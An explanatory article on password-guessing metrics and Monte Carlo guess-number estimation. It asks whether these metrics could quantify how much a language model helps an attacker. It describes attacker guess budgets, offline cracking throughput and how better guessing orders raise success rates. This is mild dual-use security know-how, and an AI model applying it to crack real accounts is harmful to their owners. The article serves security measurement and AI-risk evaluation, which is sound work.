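# Can password-guessing metrics measure how much a language model helps an attacker?

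## What is a guess number, and what is attacker uplift?

An attacker who does not know a password can try candidates one after another until one works. Many people choose the same passwords, such as "123456", so an attacker who starts with common choices gets in sooner than one who starts at random. A password's guess number is the number of candidates a guessing method goes through before it reaches that password. Security researchers use guess numbers to compare guessing methods.

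Attacker uplift, a term from AI safety testing, is the change in an attacker's success, speed or cost with an AI system, compared with a stated baseline without it. Developers consult uplift figures when they decide whether and how to release a model, but they have no standard unit for uplift.

### Trying candidates in order

*The science of guessing*, Bonneau's 2012 analysis of the passwords of almost 70 million Yahoo! users, describes an attacker who can only ask "is it x?" and get a yes or a no. The checker is whatever answers, such as a login page or a program that tests guesses against a stolen file. A wrong guess rules out only that one candidate and doesn't show how close it was.

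A guesser is any procedure that produces candidate passwords. It may be a list of words and leaked passwords with rules that append digits or swap characters, a statistical model of how people build passwords, or a language model. Some guessers also assign each candidate a probability, so the attacker can try the most likely ones first (*A Survey on Password Guessing*, 2022).

A secret's guess number is its position in the sequence of guesses a given guesser makes, so a low number means the secret is easy to guess. Kelley, Komanduri and colleagues introduced it as a measure of password strength in *Guess again (and again and again)* (2012), and used it to compare 12,000 passwords that paid participants had made up under seven sets of rules.

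An invented website has ten accounts. Three users chose "123456", two chose "sunshine", two chose "liverpool" and one chose "dragon". The other two have long random passwords. Guesser A and guesser B try the same five candidate passwords in different orders.

| Candidate | Accounts it opens | Guess number with A | Guess number with B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 123456 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| sunshine | 2 | 2 | 3 |
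| dragon | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| bluebird | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| liverpool | 2 | 5 | 1 |

The password "liverpool" has guess number 5 with A and 1 with B, perhaps because B learned from football fans' passwords. A password has a guess number only relative to a particular guesser. The two random passwords have no guess number with either guesser, because neither ever tries them.

Real guessers differ far more than this. Ur, Segreti and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Real-World Accuracies and Biases in Modeling Password Guessability*, tested four automated methods and a professional password-recovery firm on 13,345 passwords. A single password's guess number often varied by orders of magnitude between methods, even when the methods did about equally well on the whole set. The choice of word list alone can matter as much. Bonneau describes two research teams that attacked the same MySpace passwords three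 years apart, the second about a hundred times more efficiently because it had picked a better list.

An attacker can usually make only a limited number of guesses, called the guess budget. A guessing curve plots the share of secrets found against the number of guesses made, so it shows the share an attacker would find with any given budget. The figures below give the two curves for the ten accounts.

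| Guesses per account | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share found by A | 30% | 50% | 60% | 60% | 80% |
| Share found by B | 20% | 50% | 70% | 80% | 80% |

The curves cross, so a claim that one guesser is better than the other must specify how many guesses the attacker gets per account. A is better with one guess, B is better with three or four, and they do equally well with five.

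Curves for real passwords run to millions or trillions of guesses and can climb slowly. *Towards a Rigorous Statistical Analysis of Empirical Password Datasets* (2021) reports that an attacker with about 8.4 million guesses per account would find at most 14% of the passwords in a data set from the web host 000webhost, whichever of the leading guessers the attacker used. Researchers also have to stop guessing at some point, which Ur and colleagues call the guess cutoff. They record every password beyond it as "not guessed".

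### How many guesses an attacker gets

The budget depends mostly on who controls the system that checks the guesses. In online guessing, the attacker submits each candidate to the real service, which can count failures and lock the account. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, part of the US standards institute's digital identity guidelines, limits services to 100 consecutive failed attempts on one account. It also recommends resetting the count when the real owner logs in, so an attacker may get more than 100 guesses over several months.

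Offline guessing starts from a stolen file. A well-run service stores a hash of each password instead of the password itself. A hash is a scrambled value that a computer can calculate from the password but cannot feasibly turn back into it. The attacker hashes each candidate on private hardware and looks for a match in the file. Nobody can lock the attacker out, so computing power is the only limit. With a fast hash, according to Ur and colleagues, cracking tools can get through 10¹⁴ guesses (a hundred trillion) in hours. NIST therefore requires services to use a hash that is deliberately demanding to compute, so that every guess takes more computation.

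*Pushing on String*, an article about how administrators should defend a network, gives rough thresholds of at most about 10⁶ guesses per account for an online attack and at least about 10¹⁴ for a credible offline one. The offline figure assumes an attacker who works for four months on a million accounts, using 1,000 graphics processors that each make a billion guesses a second. Those inputs actually give closer to 10¹³ guesses per account, but a factor of ten hardly matters when the two thresholds are so far apart.

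The article's main point is that extra password strength inside the gap is wasted. A password that takes 10⁸ guesses and one that takes 10¹² both survive an online attack and both fall to an offline one. The same reasoning applies to guessers. A new guesser that cuts a password's guess number from 10¹² to 10⁸ is ten thousand times better on that password, but it only saves the offline attacker some computing and opens no account that the old one could not open within the same two budgets.

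Attackers also differ in whom they target. In trawling, the attacker will accept any account, so they can try the most popular password on every account, then the second most popular, and give up on users who chose less common passwords. Targeted guessing aims at one person. *Targeted online password guessing* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) describes how attackers make it effective by using the victim's personal details or a password leaked from another of the victim's accounts. The order of guesses then changes from victim to victim. For example, "liverpool" may come first for a known supporter of the club and ten-thousandth for somebody else. In targeted guessing, a guess number therefore depends on what the attacker knows about the victim as well as on the method.

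### How a language model produces a string

A language model works with tokens, which are short pieces of text: a word, part of a word or a single character. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The probability of a longer string is the product of these steps, and *States of LLM-generated Texts and Phase Transitions between them* (2025) writes out the rule, which for three tokens reads

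P(t₁ t₂ t₃) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × P(t₃ | t₁ t₂)

where the bar means "given". One of the possible tokens is an end marker that closes the string. Once the product includes that last step, the model defines a probability for every complete string, as *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) sets out, and there are infinitely many such strings.

Suppose a model gives "blue" a probability of 0.1 as the first token, "bird" a probability of 0.3 after "blue", and the end marker a probability of 0.5 after "bluebird". The string "bluebird" then has probability 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.015.

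Sampling means drawing outputs at random according to these probabilities. The program draws a token, appends it to the text, and repeats this with the new probabilities until it draws the end marker. In a thousand samples, "bluebird" should appear about fifteen times, at random positions in the sequence. The same output can appear twice in a row, and a likely one can fail to appear for a long time.

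The program can also take the most probable token at every step. *AdaSD* (2025), a paper on faster text generation, describes this option alongside sampling. It removes the randomness but produces only one string, which isn't always the most probable one. For example, if "sun" is the most likely first token at 0.2, "shine" is the most likely token after it at 0.1, and the end marker follows at 0.5, the program will produce "sunshine". That string has a probability of 0.010, which is lower than the 0.015 for "bluebird".

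Users can shift the odds with a setting called temperature. Values below 1 favor tokens that were already likely, and values above 1 raise the odds of unlikely ones. One model at two temperatures therefore amounts to two different guessers, as does one model with two prompts.

### Uplift and its baseline

Uplift is measured by comparing an attacker who has the AI system with one who doesn't. The most direct way to do this is an experiment with people. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a definition in which a controlled trial compares the abilities of groups with and without access to a model. The thresholds quoted alongside it require "material uplift" beyond other publicly available research or tools. This qualification matters because a person with a search engine and standard software is a stronger baseline than a person with nothing.

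Not everybody uses "uplift" in this way. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) found that definitions at leading organizations contradict one another. A paper from the research organization RAND counts any gain in human performance from access to AI, while the UK AI Safety Institute looks at bad actors carrying out harmful tasks. OpenAI rarely uses the term, and when it does, it has meant the change in a model's own performance from one version to the next. The guidelines include a template sentence for reporting results, with blanks for the population, the task, the kind of AI access, the size of the change and the comparison condition. When someone can't supply these details, their claim is usually too strong.

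Researchers must also choose which differences between the two attackers to measure. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, treat uplift chiefly as a reduction in the resources an attack requires. Their measures include the time a task takes compared with a human or non-AI baseline, the success rate, and how easily the AI can repeat the task against many targets. They also distinguish "capability uplift", which lets more people launch sophisticated attacks, from "throughput uplift", which makes attacks faster and more numerous. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, start from attackers who make negligible or no use of AI. They then estimate separately how much AI increases an attack's chance of success, the number of attacks, and the attackers'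 ability to target larger and better defended victims.

In the ten-account example, the measured uplift depends heavily on these choices. Suppose guesser A is an attacker's old word list, and guesser B is the guesses the same attacker makes with a language model's help. With three guesses per account, the model raises success from 60% to 70%. An attacker who wants at least 70% of the accounts has to allow five guesses per account without the model and three with it. That saves time, and it also saves money if a guess from the model costs no more than a guess from the list, which may not be true. With one guess per account, the model lowers success from 30% to 20%.

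Uplift also depends on the baseline. An attacker who already had a list as good as B would get no uplift at any budget. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from another field, argues that well-resourced groups may gain less in relative terms because they can already do so much, and recommends separate figures for separate groups of users.

Password researchers routinely make this kind of comparison by running two guessers against the same secrets and counting the guesses each one needs. If one guesser represents an attacker's current tools and the other adds a language model, the difference in guesses might give a figure for uplift that people could compare across models. Counting guesses works for passwords because each guesser tries its candidates in some order and each account has one right answer that the checker recognizes. But a sampled language model doesn't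 come with such an order, and an attacker who wants a convincing phishing email could use many different texts.

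## Which number best describes how hard secrets are to guess?

A guess number describes one secret. The figures researchers have used to summarize all the passwords on a website can contradict each other badly. The same passwords can look unbreakable by one measure and almost worthless by another, because each measure fits a different attacker. An attacker who makes two guesses at every account and moves on has a much easier job than one who keeps guessing until every account is open.

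A hypothetical service shows how much the measures can differ. Half of its users have the same secret, another quarter share a second one, and each of the rest has one of a million other strings, all equally likely. If p₁ is the probability of the most popular secret, p₂ that of the second most popular, and so on, then p₁ = 0.5, p₂ = 0.25, and each of the million strings has a probability of 0.00000025.

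All the measures below except Shannon entropy assume an attacker who knows these probabilities exactly and tries the secrets from most to least probable. No real attacker knows that much, but Bonneau preferred this ideal attacker because results from real cracking software depend on the word list and settings used.

### Shannon entropy and min-entropy

The best-known measure of uncertainty is Shannon entropy, which Claude Shannon introduced in 1948 in his work on communication. Its unit is the bit, and its formula is

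H = p₁ × log₂(1/p₁) + p₂ × log₂(1/p₂) + p₃ × log₂(1/p₃) + …

For the invented service this comes to about 6.5 bits, the entropy of a secret drawn evenly from 89 strings. Most of the service's accounts are much easier to guess than such a secret, and some are much harder. Two guesses open 75% of the accounts, but they would find one of 89 equally likely strings only about 2% of the time. An attacker who wants every account may need a million guesses for some of them.

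Entropy fails here because it describes an attacker who can ask whether the secret is in a given set, which a login page doesn't answer. Bonneau points out that entropy measures, to within one question, the average number of such questions the attacker needs. At the invented service, this attacker would first ask about the most popular secret, then about the second most popular, and then keep halving the million remaining strings. The halving takes about 20 questions, so the attacker finds every secret within 22 questions, and the average is about 6.5.

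People have also used "entropy" to mean a cruder score for a single password, based on its length and the kinds of characters in it. NIST published one such rule of thumb in 2006. *Statistical Metrics for Individual Password Strength* (Bonneau, 2012) compared the rule's scores with the passwords leaked from the website RockYou in 2009. The rule gave 18 bits to both "password", which 59,462 RockYou users had chosen, and "jcb82", which none had.

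Min-entropy uses only the most popular secret:

H∞ = log₂(1/p₁)

Min-entropy describes an attacker who makes one guess at each account and then gives up. It is 1 bit at the invented service, so this attacker would get into about half of the accounts. When all the measures in this section are in bits, min-entropy is never higher than the others, which makes it a cautious choice for someone designing a system. But it doesn't measure how successful any guesses after the first would be.

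### The average number of guesses

Guessing entropy, also known as guesswork, looks like the natural measure for an attacker who tries one candidate at a time. It is the average number of guesses needed to find a secret:

G = 1 × p₁ + 2 × p₂ + 3 × p₃ + …

The two popular secrets add 1 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.25 = 1 guess to the average. The million other strings sit at positions 3 to 1,000,002, so finding one of them takes about 500,002 guesses on average. A quarter of the users have such a string, which adds about 125,001 guesses. The overall average is about 125,002 guesses, although two guesses are enough for three quarters of the users.

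The average therefore describes an attacker who never gives up on any account, and a few users with very strong secrets can dominate it. Bonneau found this in the RockYou leak, where more than twenty of the 32 million passwords appear to be random 128-bit strings. Finding one of those takes about 2¹²⁷ guesses on average, and the users who chose them make up more than one in 2²¹ (about two million) of the total. So even if every other password took no guesses, the average would be at least 2¹²⁷ ÷ 2²¹ = 2¹⁰⁶, or about 8 × 10³¹ guesses. At a trillion guesses a second, that is more than two trillion years per account.

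Yet 290,729 users in the same leak shared the most common password, "123456". In *The science of password guessing*, a blog post about this research, Bonneau called guesswork "a hopelessly conservative attacker model".

The average does have a mathematical link to Shannon entropy. Massey (1994), in *Guessing and Entropy*, proved that whenever the entropy H is at least 2 bits,

G ≥ ¼ × 2ᴴ + 1

High entropy thus guarantees a high average number of guesses, but the guarantee is weak at the invented service. An entropy of 6.5 bits ensures an average of at least 23 guesses there, while the true average is over five thousand times that.

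Massey also showed that entropy sets no useful upper limit on the average number of guesses, which can be arbitrarily large even when the entropy is close to zero. His construction has one very likely secret and many unlikely ones. For example, if one secret has a probability of 99.8% and the rest is spread evenly over about a million others, the entropy is only 0.06 bits, but the average is about 1,000 guesses, almost all of which go to the one user in five hundred with an unlikely secret.

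Bonneau notes that people have sometimes used Massey's result to justify entropy as a measure of guessing difficulty. The result gives a lower bound on the average number of guesses across all accounts, but an attacker who skips the hardest accounts can make fewer guesses per account than that average.

### Attackers who stop early

Three measures describe attackers who stop early. The simplest is the β-success-rate, which Serdar Boztaş formalized in 1999. It is the share of accounts that an attacker opens with β guesses at each:

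λ(β) = p₁ + p₂ + … + pᵦ

This fits online guessing, with β as the guess limit. At the invented service, λ(1) is 50%, λ(2) is 75% and λ(100) is still only 75.002%, so cutting the limit from a hundred guesses to two would barely reduce the attacker's success.

The α-work-factor turns the question around. It is the smallest number of guesses per account that opens at least a share α of the accounts:

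μ(α) = the smallest m for which λ(m) ≥ α

John Pliam formalized this measure. It suits an offline attacker who aims to crack a certain share of the passwords in a stolen file, such as half, and wants to know how many guesses to prepare.

An attacker with such a list doesn't use all of it on every account, because the guessing stops when a candidate works. Bonneau introduced α-guesswork to allow for this. Write m for the α-work-factor and s for the share that m guesses actually open. Then the average number of guesses per account is

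G(α) = (1 − s) × m + 1 × p₁ + 2 × p₂ + … + m × pₘ

The term (1 − s) × m covers the accounts the attacker fails to break, each of which takes the full m guesses. The other terms cover the accounts the attacker breaks within m guesses. When α is 100%, the attacker breaks every account and the formula becomes ordinary guessing entropy.

The invented service gives these results:

| Share of accounts wanted | Most guesses at any account (α-work-factor) | Average guesses per account (α-guesswork) |
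| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 75% | 2 | 1.5 |
| 76% | 40,002 | 9,802 |
| 90% | 600,002 | 105,002 |
| 100% | 1,000,002 | 125,002 |

The jump between 75% and 76% occurs because the attacker runs out of popular secrets. Breaking into one more percent of the accounts takes thousands of times as much guessing as the first 75% did.

### Converting guesses to bits

One of these measures is a percentage and the other two are numbers of guesses, so they are hard to compare directly. Bonneau converts all of them to an effective key length, which is the length in bits of a uniformly random secret that would be equally hard to guess. A 10-bit secret, for instance, is one of 1,024 equally likely strings.

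The conversion is easiest for the β-success-rate. If there are N equally likely strings, β guesses succeed with probability β/N. Setting this equal to λ(β) and solving for N gives β/λ(β), and the logarithm turns that into bits. The other conversions follow the same idea:

| Measure | Effective key length |
| --- | --- |
| β-success-rate | log₂(β / λ(β)) |
| α-work-factor | log₂(m / s) |
| α-guesswork | log₂(2 × G(α) / s − 1) − log₂(2 − s) |

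Each wrong guess rules out a candidate, so guessing gets more efficient the longer an attacker stays with one account. The second term in the last formula corrects for this. Without it, a uniformly random secret would seem up to one bit harder to guess for attackers who want only a few accounts.

The formulas use s, the share of secrets the attacker actually guesses, instead of α, the share the attacker wanted to guess. Bonneau's doctoral thesis, *Guessing human-chosen secrets* (2012), shows why with South Korean surnames, about 22% of which are Kim. An attacker who wants to guess only 1% of them still has to make one guess, and guessing Kim gets 22%. Using 22% in the formula gives the correct 2.2 bits, while using 1% would give 6.6. If the formula used α, the same names would seem harder to guess when the attacker wanted a smaller share.

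For the invented service, the α-work-factor is 1.4 bits for an attacker who wants 75% of the accounts and 15.7 bits for one who wants 76%. The α-guesswork figures are 1.3 and 14.3 bits. The two measures never differ by more than one bit when the attacker wants half the accounts or fewer. Bonneau therefore often uses the work-factor, which anyone can calculate from a published result of the form "a list of this size opened this share of the accounts".

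The effective key lengths of independent secrets do not add up as their Shannon entropies do. Suppose an attacker has to guess two independent secrets from the invented service and learns only whether the pair is right. The entropy of the pair is twice 6.5, or 13 bits. But opening 75% of such accounts takes about 1.5 million guesses, an effective key length of 20.9 bits, although that of each secret alone is only 1.4 bits. The sum can also be too high. Bonneau proves in the thesis that, for some distributions, guessing several independent secrets together is only negligibly harder than guessing one of them.

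### Why one figure isn't enough

An attacker can open 75% of the accounts at the invented service with two guesses per account. That would still be true if the million rare strings became a trillion, but the average number of guesses needed would rise from about 125,000 to about 125 billion, and Shannon entropy from 6.5 to 11.5 bits.

Pliam, Boztaş and Bonneau each proved theorems of this kind. In Bonneau's version, for any share of accounts below 100% and any gap in bits, there is a set of secrets whose entropy and average both exceed the α-work-factor for that share by at least that gap. A high average therefore does not guarantee much work for an attacker who is willing to give up on some accounts. In *The Disparity between Work and Entropy in Cryptology* (1998), Pliam had already disputed the common belief that entropy indicates the work in a brute-force attack.

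Replacing the average with a partial measure at one fixed share, such as half the accounts, doesn't solve the problem. Bonneau proved that the gap between the measures at any two shares can also be arbitrarily large. With a trillion rare strings, an attacker who wants 75% of the accounts still needs two guesses for each, while one who wants 76% needs 40 billion. Reporting only one of these figures would badly mislead readers who need the other.

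Bonneau's thesis notes that a gap of n bits requires at least 2^n possible secrets. Passwords easily allow large gaps because they can be arbitrarily long. There are only 10,000 four-digit PINs, so no measure, and therefore no gap, can exceed 13.3 bits.

The measures disagree about real PINs. Bonneau analyzed 204,508 unlock codes that the developer of an iPhone app had published. The average number of guesses needed to find a code corresponds to 11.8 bits, not far below the 13.3 bits of randomly assigned codes. But an attacker with three guesses would get into 9.2% of the phones, which corresponds to only 5 bits. If the codes were random, the attacker would get into 0.03%. A manufacturer who looked only at the average would think the codes were nearly as good as random ones, even though a thief with three tries would be about 300 times as likely to guess them.

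Shannon entropy may be more useful when combined with the variance of log₂(1/p), which measures how much that quantity differs between secrets. *Exploring Marginal Guesswork with the Theorem of Berry-Esséen* (Glaser, 2025) uses both figures to derive an approximate formula for the α-work-factor at a fixed share. At the invented service, log₂(1/p) is 1 or 2 bits for the popular secrets and almost 22 for the rest, so no secret has the average value of 6.5. The formula is asymptotic, meaning it becomes accurate only in a limit, and it still requires specifying which share the attacker wants.

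Bonneau concludes that a complete picture requires the whole guessing curve. He plots effective key length against the share of accounts. Uniformly random secrets give a flat line, because an attacker gains no efficiency by settling for fewer accounts. Secrets that people choose give a line that starts low and climbs. For the invented service, the line stays below 1.5 bits up to a share of 75% and reaches 15.7 bits at 76%.

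For people who need something shorter, he suggests the success rate with ten guesses as a benchmark for online attacks, and the α-work-factor or α-guesswork for half of the accounts as a benchmark for offline attacks.

### What the Yahoo passwords showed

Bonneau applied these measures to the passwords of 69,301,337 Yahoo users. The formulas use only the probabilities of the secrets, so he needed to know how often each password occurred but not what it was.

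The collection ran for 48 hours in May 2011 on a random selection of Yahoo's login servers. A program combined each password with the same long random value and hashed the result, so it could count how many users shared a password by counting identical hashes. It also kept a list of hashed usernames to avoid counting anyone twice. The random value was destroyed before the analysis, after which nobody could test guesses against the hashes. The program kept separate counts for 328 groups of users, by age, language and so on, although some groups were too small to use.

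The most popular password belonged to 1.08% of the users. Ten guesses per account would open about 1.8% of the accounts, which corresponds to 9.1 bits. An attacker who wants half of the accounts would need a list of about two million passwords, and the estimated α-guesswork for that attack is 21.6 bits. Bonneau's rule of thumb is that passwords provide fewer than 10 bits of security against online guessing and about 20 bits against an ideal offline attacker. He adds that Yahoo placed very few restrictions on these passwords and that stricter rules might produce much stronger ones.

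Comparisons between groups show why both figures matter:

| Users | Bits against ten guesses | Bits against an attacker who wants half the accounts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All Yahoo users | 9.1 | 21.6 |
| Women | 9.3 | 21.1 |
| Men | 8.8 | 21.8 |
| German speakers | 9.7 | 19.7 |
| Users of Yahoo's shopping service | 10.5 | 21.4 |
| RockYou leak | 8.9 | 19.8 |
| Battlefield Heroes leak | 9.8 | 20.0 |

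German speakers' passwords were stronger than the average user's against an attacker limited to ten guesses, but weaker against the offline attacker. Whether their passwords count as stronger therefore depends on the attacker. The same is true when comparing men's and women's passwords, although the differences are smaller.

People who used the shopping service had a payment card on file, and they seem to have avoided the most obvious passwords. Ten guesses per account would open about 0.7% of their accounts. But Bonneau couldn't distinguish their passwords from everybody else's in how well they resisted the offline attacker. Among all the groups he could measure, the figure for guessing half of the accounts ranged from 17.0 to 26.6 bits.

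### Which figures a sample can settle

Even a set of 69 million passwords is only a sample of what people might choose, and 42.5% of the observations in it were passwords that occurred only once. This share also estimates the chance that the next user's password would not already be in the sample, so new passwords were still appearing often when the collection ended.

This problem is worst for measures that include every password. Suppose a researcher samples 10,000 users of the invented service. The sample contains only about 2,500 of the million rare strings, nearly all of them appearing once, so the researcher calculates an average of about 310 guesses. A sample of a million users raises the estimate to about 25,000, a fifth of the true average of 125,002. But the sample of 10,000 is enough to estimate the success rate of two guesses to within about one percentage point.

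Bonneau found the same pattern when he calculated each measure on random parts of the Yahoo data:

| Measure | What happened as the sample grew |
| --- | --- |
| Min-entropy | Accurate to within 0.1 bit from about 16,000 users |
| Success rate with ten guesses | Settled almost as quickly |
| α-work-factor for 25% of accounts | Settled at about 4 million users |
| α-work-factor for 50% of accounts | Just out of reach at 69 million, so he estimated it with a fitted model |
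| Shannon entropy, guessing entropy, number of different passwords | Still rising at 69 million |

No realistic sample is large enough to determine the value in the last row. A researcher would need many times more than 2¹²⁸ observations to confirm that a few odd-looking passwords really are random 128-bit strings. The RockYou average of 2¹⁰⁶ is only a lower limit, and it depends on those strings being as random as they look.

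The figure for half of the accounts is also somewhat uncertain. According to Bonneau's thesis, the Yahoo data give reliable direct estimates only up to about 44% of the accounts. Beyond that, he used a formula that linguists had developed for word frequencies, although a statistical test firmly rejected the hypothesis that the passwords follow it. The formula's estimates were fairly stable across sample sizes, but that doesn't guarantee they are correct. For half of the accounts, it gave an α-work-factor of 22.3 to 22.5 bits with only 500,000 users and 22.0 bits with all 69 million.

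Blocki and Liu later replaced such rules of thumb with proven limits in *Towards a Rigorous Statistical Analysis of Empirical Password Datasets*. One method sets aside 25,000 passwords from a sample, lists the most common passwords in the rest, and counts how many of the 25,000 are on the list. After a small allowance for chance, this count gives a lower limit on how well an ideal attacker would do with the same number of guesses. Other methods give upper limits, and each limit has at most a 1% chance of being wrong.

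They found that a curve taken directly from a sample is accurate as long as the number of guesses is much smaller than the sample. For some larger numbers of guesses, it clearly overstates the attacker's success, because a list of every password in the sample opens every account in the sample, however strong the passwords are. In their example, 2³³ people, more than the world's population, all have random 56-bit passwords. The curve from that sample would reach 100% after 2³³ guesses, but the true success rate would be about one in eight million.

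### Measuring a guesser instead of the secrets

All of these figures assume an attacker who already knows the best guessing order. A language model that helps an attacker doesn't change which passwords people have chosen, so it doesn't change any of the figures. It may, however, bring the attacker's own order closer to the best one.

The β-success-rate is easy to adapt to a particular guesser. A researcher adds up the probabilities of the first β candidates the guesser tries, instead of those of the β most popular secrets. Bonneau did this with the Yahoo data. A list of the thousand most popular passwords among French speakers opened 10.0% of French speakers' accounts, while a list of the thousand most popular among Vietnamese speakers opened 2.1% of them.

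No guesser can beat the ideal curve unless the attacker knows something about individual users. The distance to that curve shows how much a guesser could be improved. For the 000webhost passwords, the distance is large. With 8.4 million guesses per account, the leading guessers found at most 14% of the passwords, while Blocki and Liu calculate that an ideal attacker would find at least 39%. A new guesser, with or without a language model, could therefore more than double the share found with that many guesses.

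A real guesser may never try some of the secrets, in which case its average number of guesses is undefined. The α-work-factor is defined only up to the largest share of secrets that the guesser ever finds. The β-success-rate is always defined, because a secret that the guesser misses counts as not found.

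## How is a guess number estimated without making every guess?

The direct way to find a guess number is to run the guesser and count guesses until it reaches the password, but this soon takes too much computation. *Monte Carlo Strength Evaluation* (Dell'Amico and Filippone, 2015) reports that Kelley and colleagues kept a cluster of 64 computers busy for several days to simulate about 2⁴⁵ guesses (35 trillion) by one method. Some passwords have far higher guess numbers. At a trillion guesses a second, it would take about 38,000 years to reach a password with guess number 2⁸⁰.

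Besides counting guesses, a program has to sort them from most to least probable, because a statistical model doesn't produce them in that order. Dell'Amico and Filippone described doing this efficiently as an open problem.

Calculating the probability a model gives to one password is much easier than calculating its guess number, and some researchers have compared guessers by these probabilities instead. But the same probability can correspond to very different guess numbers in two models. A password with a probability of 2⁻¹⁵ could be the first guess of one model and the thousandth of another. When Dell'Amico and Filippone compared passwords with the same guess number under different models, the probabilities sometimes differed by orders of magnitude.

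### Weighting a random sample

Their solution, the Monte Carlo estimator, replaces the full list of guesses with a random sample. It has four steps:

1. Draw n strings at random from the model, allowing repeats.
2. Calculate the model's probability for each sampled string and for the target password.
3. Ignore every sampled string that is not more probable than the target.
4. Give each remaining string a weight of 1 divided by its probability, add up the weights, and divide the total by n.

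The result estimates how many strings the model ranks above the target. Adding one gives the guess number.

Suppose a model can produce only four strings, and the target is "dragon". In a sample of eight that happens to match the probabilities exactly, the calculation goes as follows:

| String | Probability | Weight | Times drawn | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 123456 | 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 4 × 2 ÷ 8 = 1 |
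| sunshine | 0.25 | 4 | 2 | 2 × 4 ÷ 8 = 1 |
| dragon | 0.125 | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| bluebird | 0.125 | 8 | 1 | 0 |

The contributions add up to 2, so "dragon" has guess number 3. The weights work because "123456" comes up twice as often as "sunshine" but counts half as much each time. On average, every string above the target contributes 1, however probable it is, so the total estimates how many strings are above the target.

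Most samples don't match the probabilities exactly. If "123456" came up five times and "sunshine" once, the total would be 1.75. If each came up three times, it would be 2.25. Dell'Amico and Filippone proved that these errors average to zero and that their typical size is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size. In this example, the standard deviation is 0.5 with eight draws and about 0.014 with 10,000.

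The estimator also gives "bluebird" guess number 3, because it is exactly as probable as "dragon", although one of them has to come fourth. In *Revisiting Monte Carlo Strength Evaluation*, Stanek (2024) considers this prudent for security because it gives tied passwords the lowest strength they could have.

The same sample can be used for any number of target passwords. The program sorts the sampled strings by probability and stores the running total of their weights. It can then estimate each new password's guess number with a single lookup. This lets researchers plot guessing curves that would take too many guesses to compute directly. Dell'Amico and Filippone trained several models on ten million leaked passwords and estimated how each would do against the RockYou passwords with up to 2⁸⁰ guesses.

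No model was best at every number of guesses. A probabilistic context-free grammar (PCFG) learns patterns such as "three letters, then three digits" and how often people fill them with particular strings. It did best at first but would never have guessed about a third of the passwords. As the number of guesses grew, the lead passed to a model that predicts each character from the previous three, and then to one that uses only the previous two.

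### How accurate the estimates are

For passwords that are fairly easy to guess, researchers can check the estimates by listing the guesses. Dell'Amico and Filippone did this for every password with a probability above 2⁻²⁰ and found the estimates almost indistinguishable from the true positions in the list. A sample of 100 to 1,000 strings was enough to get the order of magnitude right, and 100,000 strings reduced the error to about 1%.

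Estimates for strong passwords are less precise because they depend on which improbable strings happen to be sampled. In a sample of 10,000, a string with a probability of one in a trillion adds 100 million to the estimate for any less probable password, but it adds nothing if it isn't drawn.

Stanek tested three changes to the method, including one that handles duplicate probabilities. Many sampled strings have the same probability as another string in the sample and add no detail. In a sample of 10,000 strings from one PCFG, 45% were duplicates of this kind. Stanek's program keeps drawing strings until it has the desired number of different probabilities, and merges the duplicates without changing the final running total. In a test on about 92,000 passwords, this reduced the error, weighted by each password's probability, from 16.54 to 11.79.

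Much of that gain may come from drawing more strings. A PCFG trained on less data needed about 23,500 draws to produce 10,000 different probabilities. By the square-root rule, a sample of that size alone should cut the error by about a third, and the measured cut was 29%.

Another of Stanek's changes narrows the lookup with a small precomputed table, which makes it more than twice as fast. The third interpolates between sampled probabilities, but Stanek doesn't recommend it for improving precision because it made the estimates worse in a substantial fraction of the experiments. The estimates for rare passwords remain poor.

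An estimator that is right on average can still be badly wrong in a particular case. In *Confident Monte Carlo*, Liu, Blocki and Bai trained a PCFG on passwords from the Battlefield Heroes leak and tested it on 25,000 others from the same leak. The model gave 43% of the test passwords a probability of zero, so it could never guess more than 57% of them. But the estimated share guessed jumped to 100% at about 10²⁰ guesses, because the estimator gives a zero-probability password a large but finite guess number, the sum of the weights of the whole sample.

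Liu and colleagues therefore calculate a range for each guess number, with a stated chance of being wrong. For a password their PCFG assigns a probability of 10⁻¹¹, the range is 190 million to 390 million guesses. At a probability of 10⁻¹⁹, it is 2.3 × 10¹⁵ to 1.3 × 10¹⁷, so the upper end is more than fifty times the lower.

They also show that no method that only draws samples and looks up probabilities can always give a narrow range. In the first of two invented models, the most probable string has probability 1/2, the next 1/4, the next 1/8, and so on. The second model is the same, except that about 1.1 trillion very rare strings replace strings 41 to 80 and share their total probability. The string with guess number 81 in the first model therefore has a guess number of about 1.1 trillion in the second, but a sample of a million strings has only about a one-in-a-million chance of including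 a string that distinguishes the two models.

Liu and colleagues don't suggest that real password models look like this. In their experiments, the ordinary estimates of the guessing curve were plausible up to about 10²⁰ guesses. For most numbers of guesses between 170,000 and 10²⁰, the upper and lower limits were less than five percentage points apart.

Such limits can also show whether one guesser really outperforms another. Liu and colleagues compared a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, with a model that predicts each character from the previous three. On the Battlefield Heroes passwords, the transformer's lower limit was above the simpler model's upper limit at every budget of about 10¹¹ guesses or more, so the difference is unlikely to be due to estimation error.

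### Which guessers the method can handle

To use the estimator, the researcher must be able to calculate the probability of any string and draw samples with exactly those probabilities.

A language model that generates text token by token can meet both requirements, because multiplying the probabilities of the tokens gives the probability of the string. The calculation is more complicated when the model can spell the same string with different tokens, as *Revisiting the Estimation of Unigram Surprisal in Computational Psycholinguistics* (2026) notes for ordinary words.

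The samples must also come from the same probabilities that set the weights. At a very high temperature, a program would draw the four strings in the table about equally often. If the researcher still used the old weights, the estimate for "dragon" would settle at 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 4 = 1.5 instead of 2, and a larger sample wouldn't correct it.

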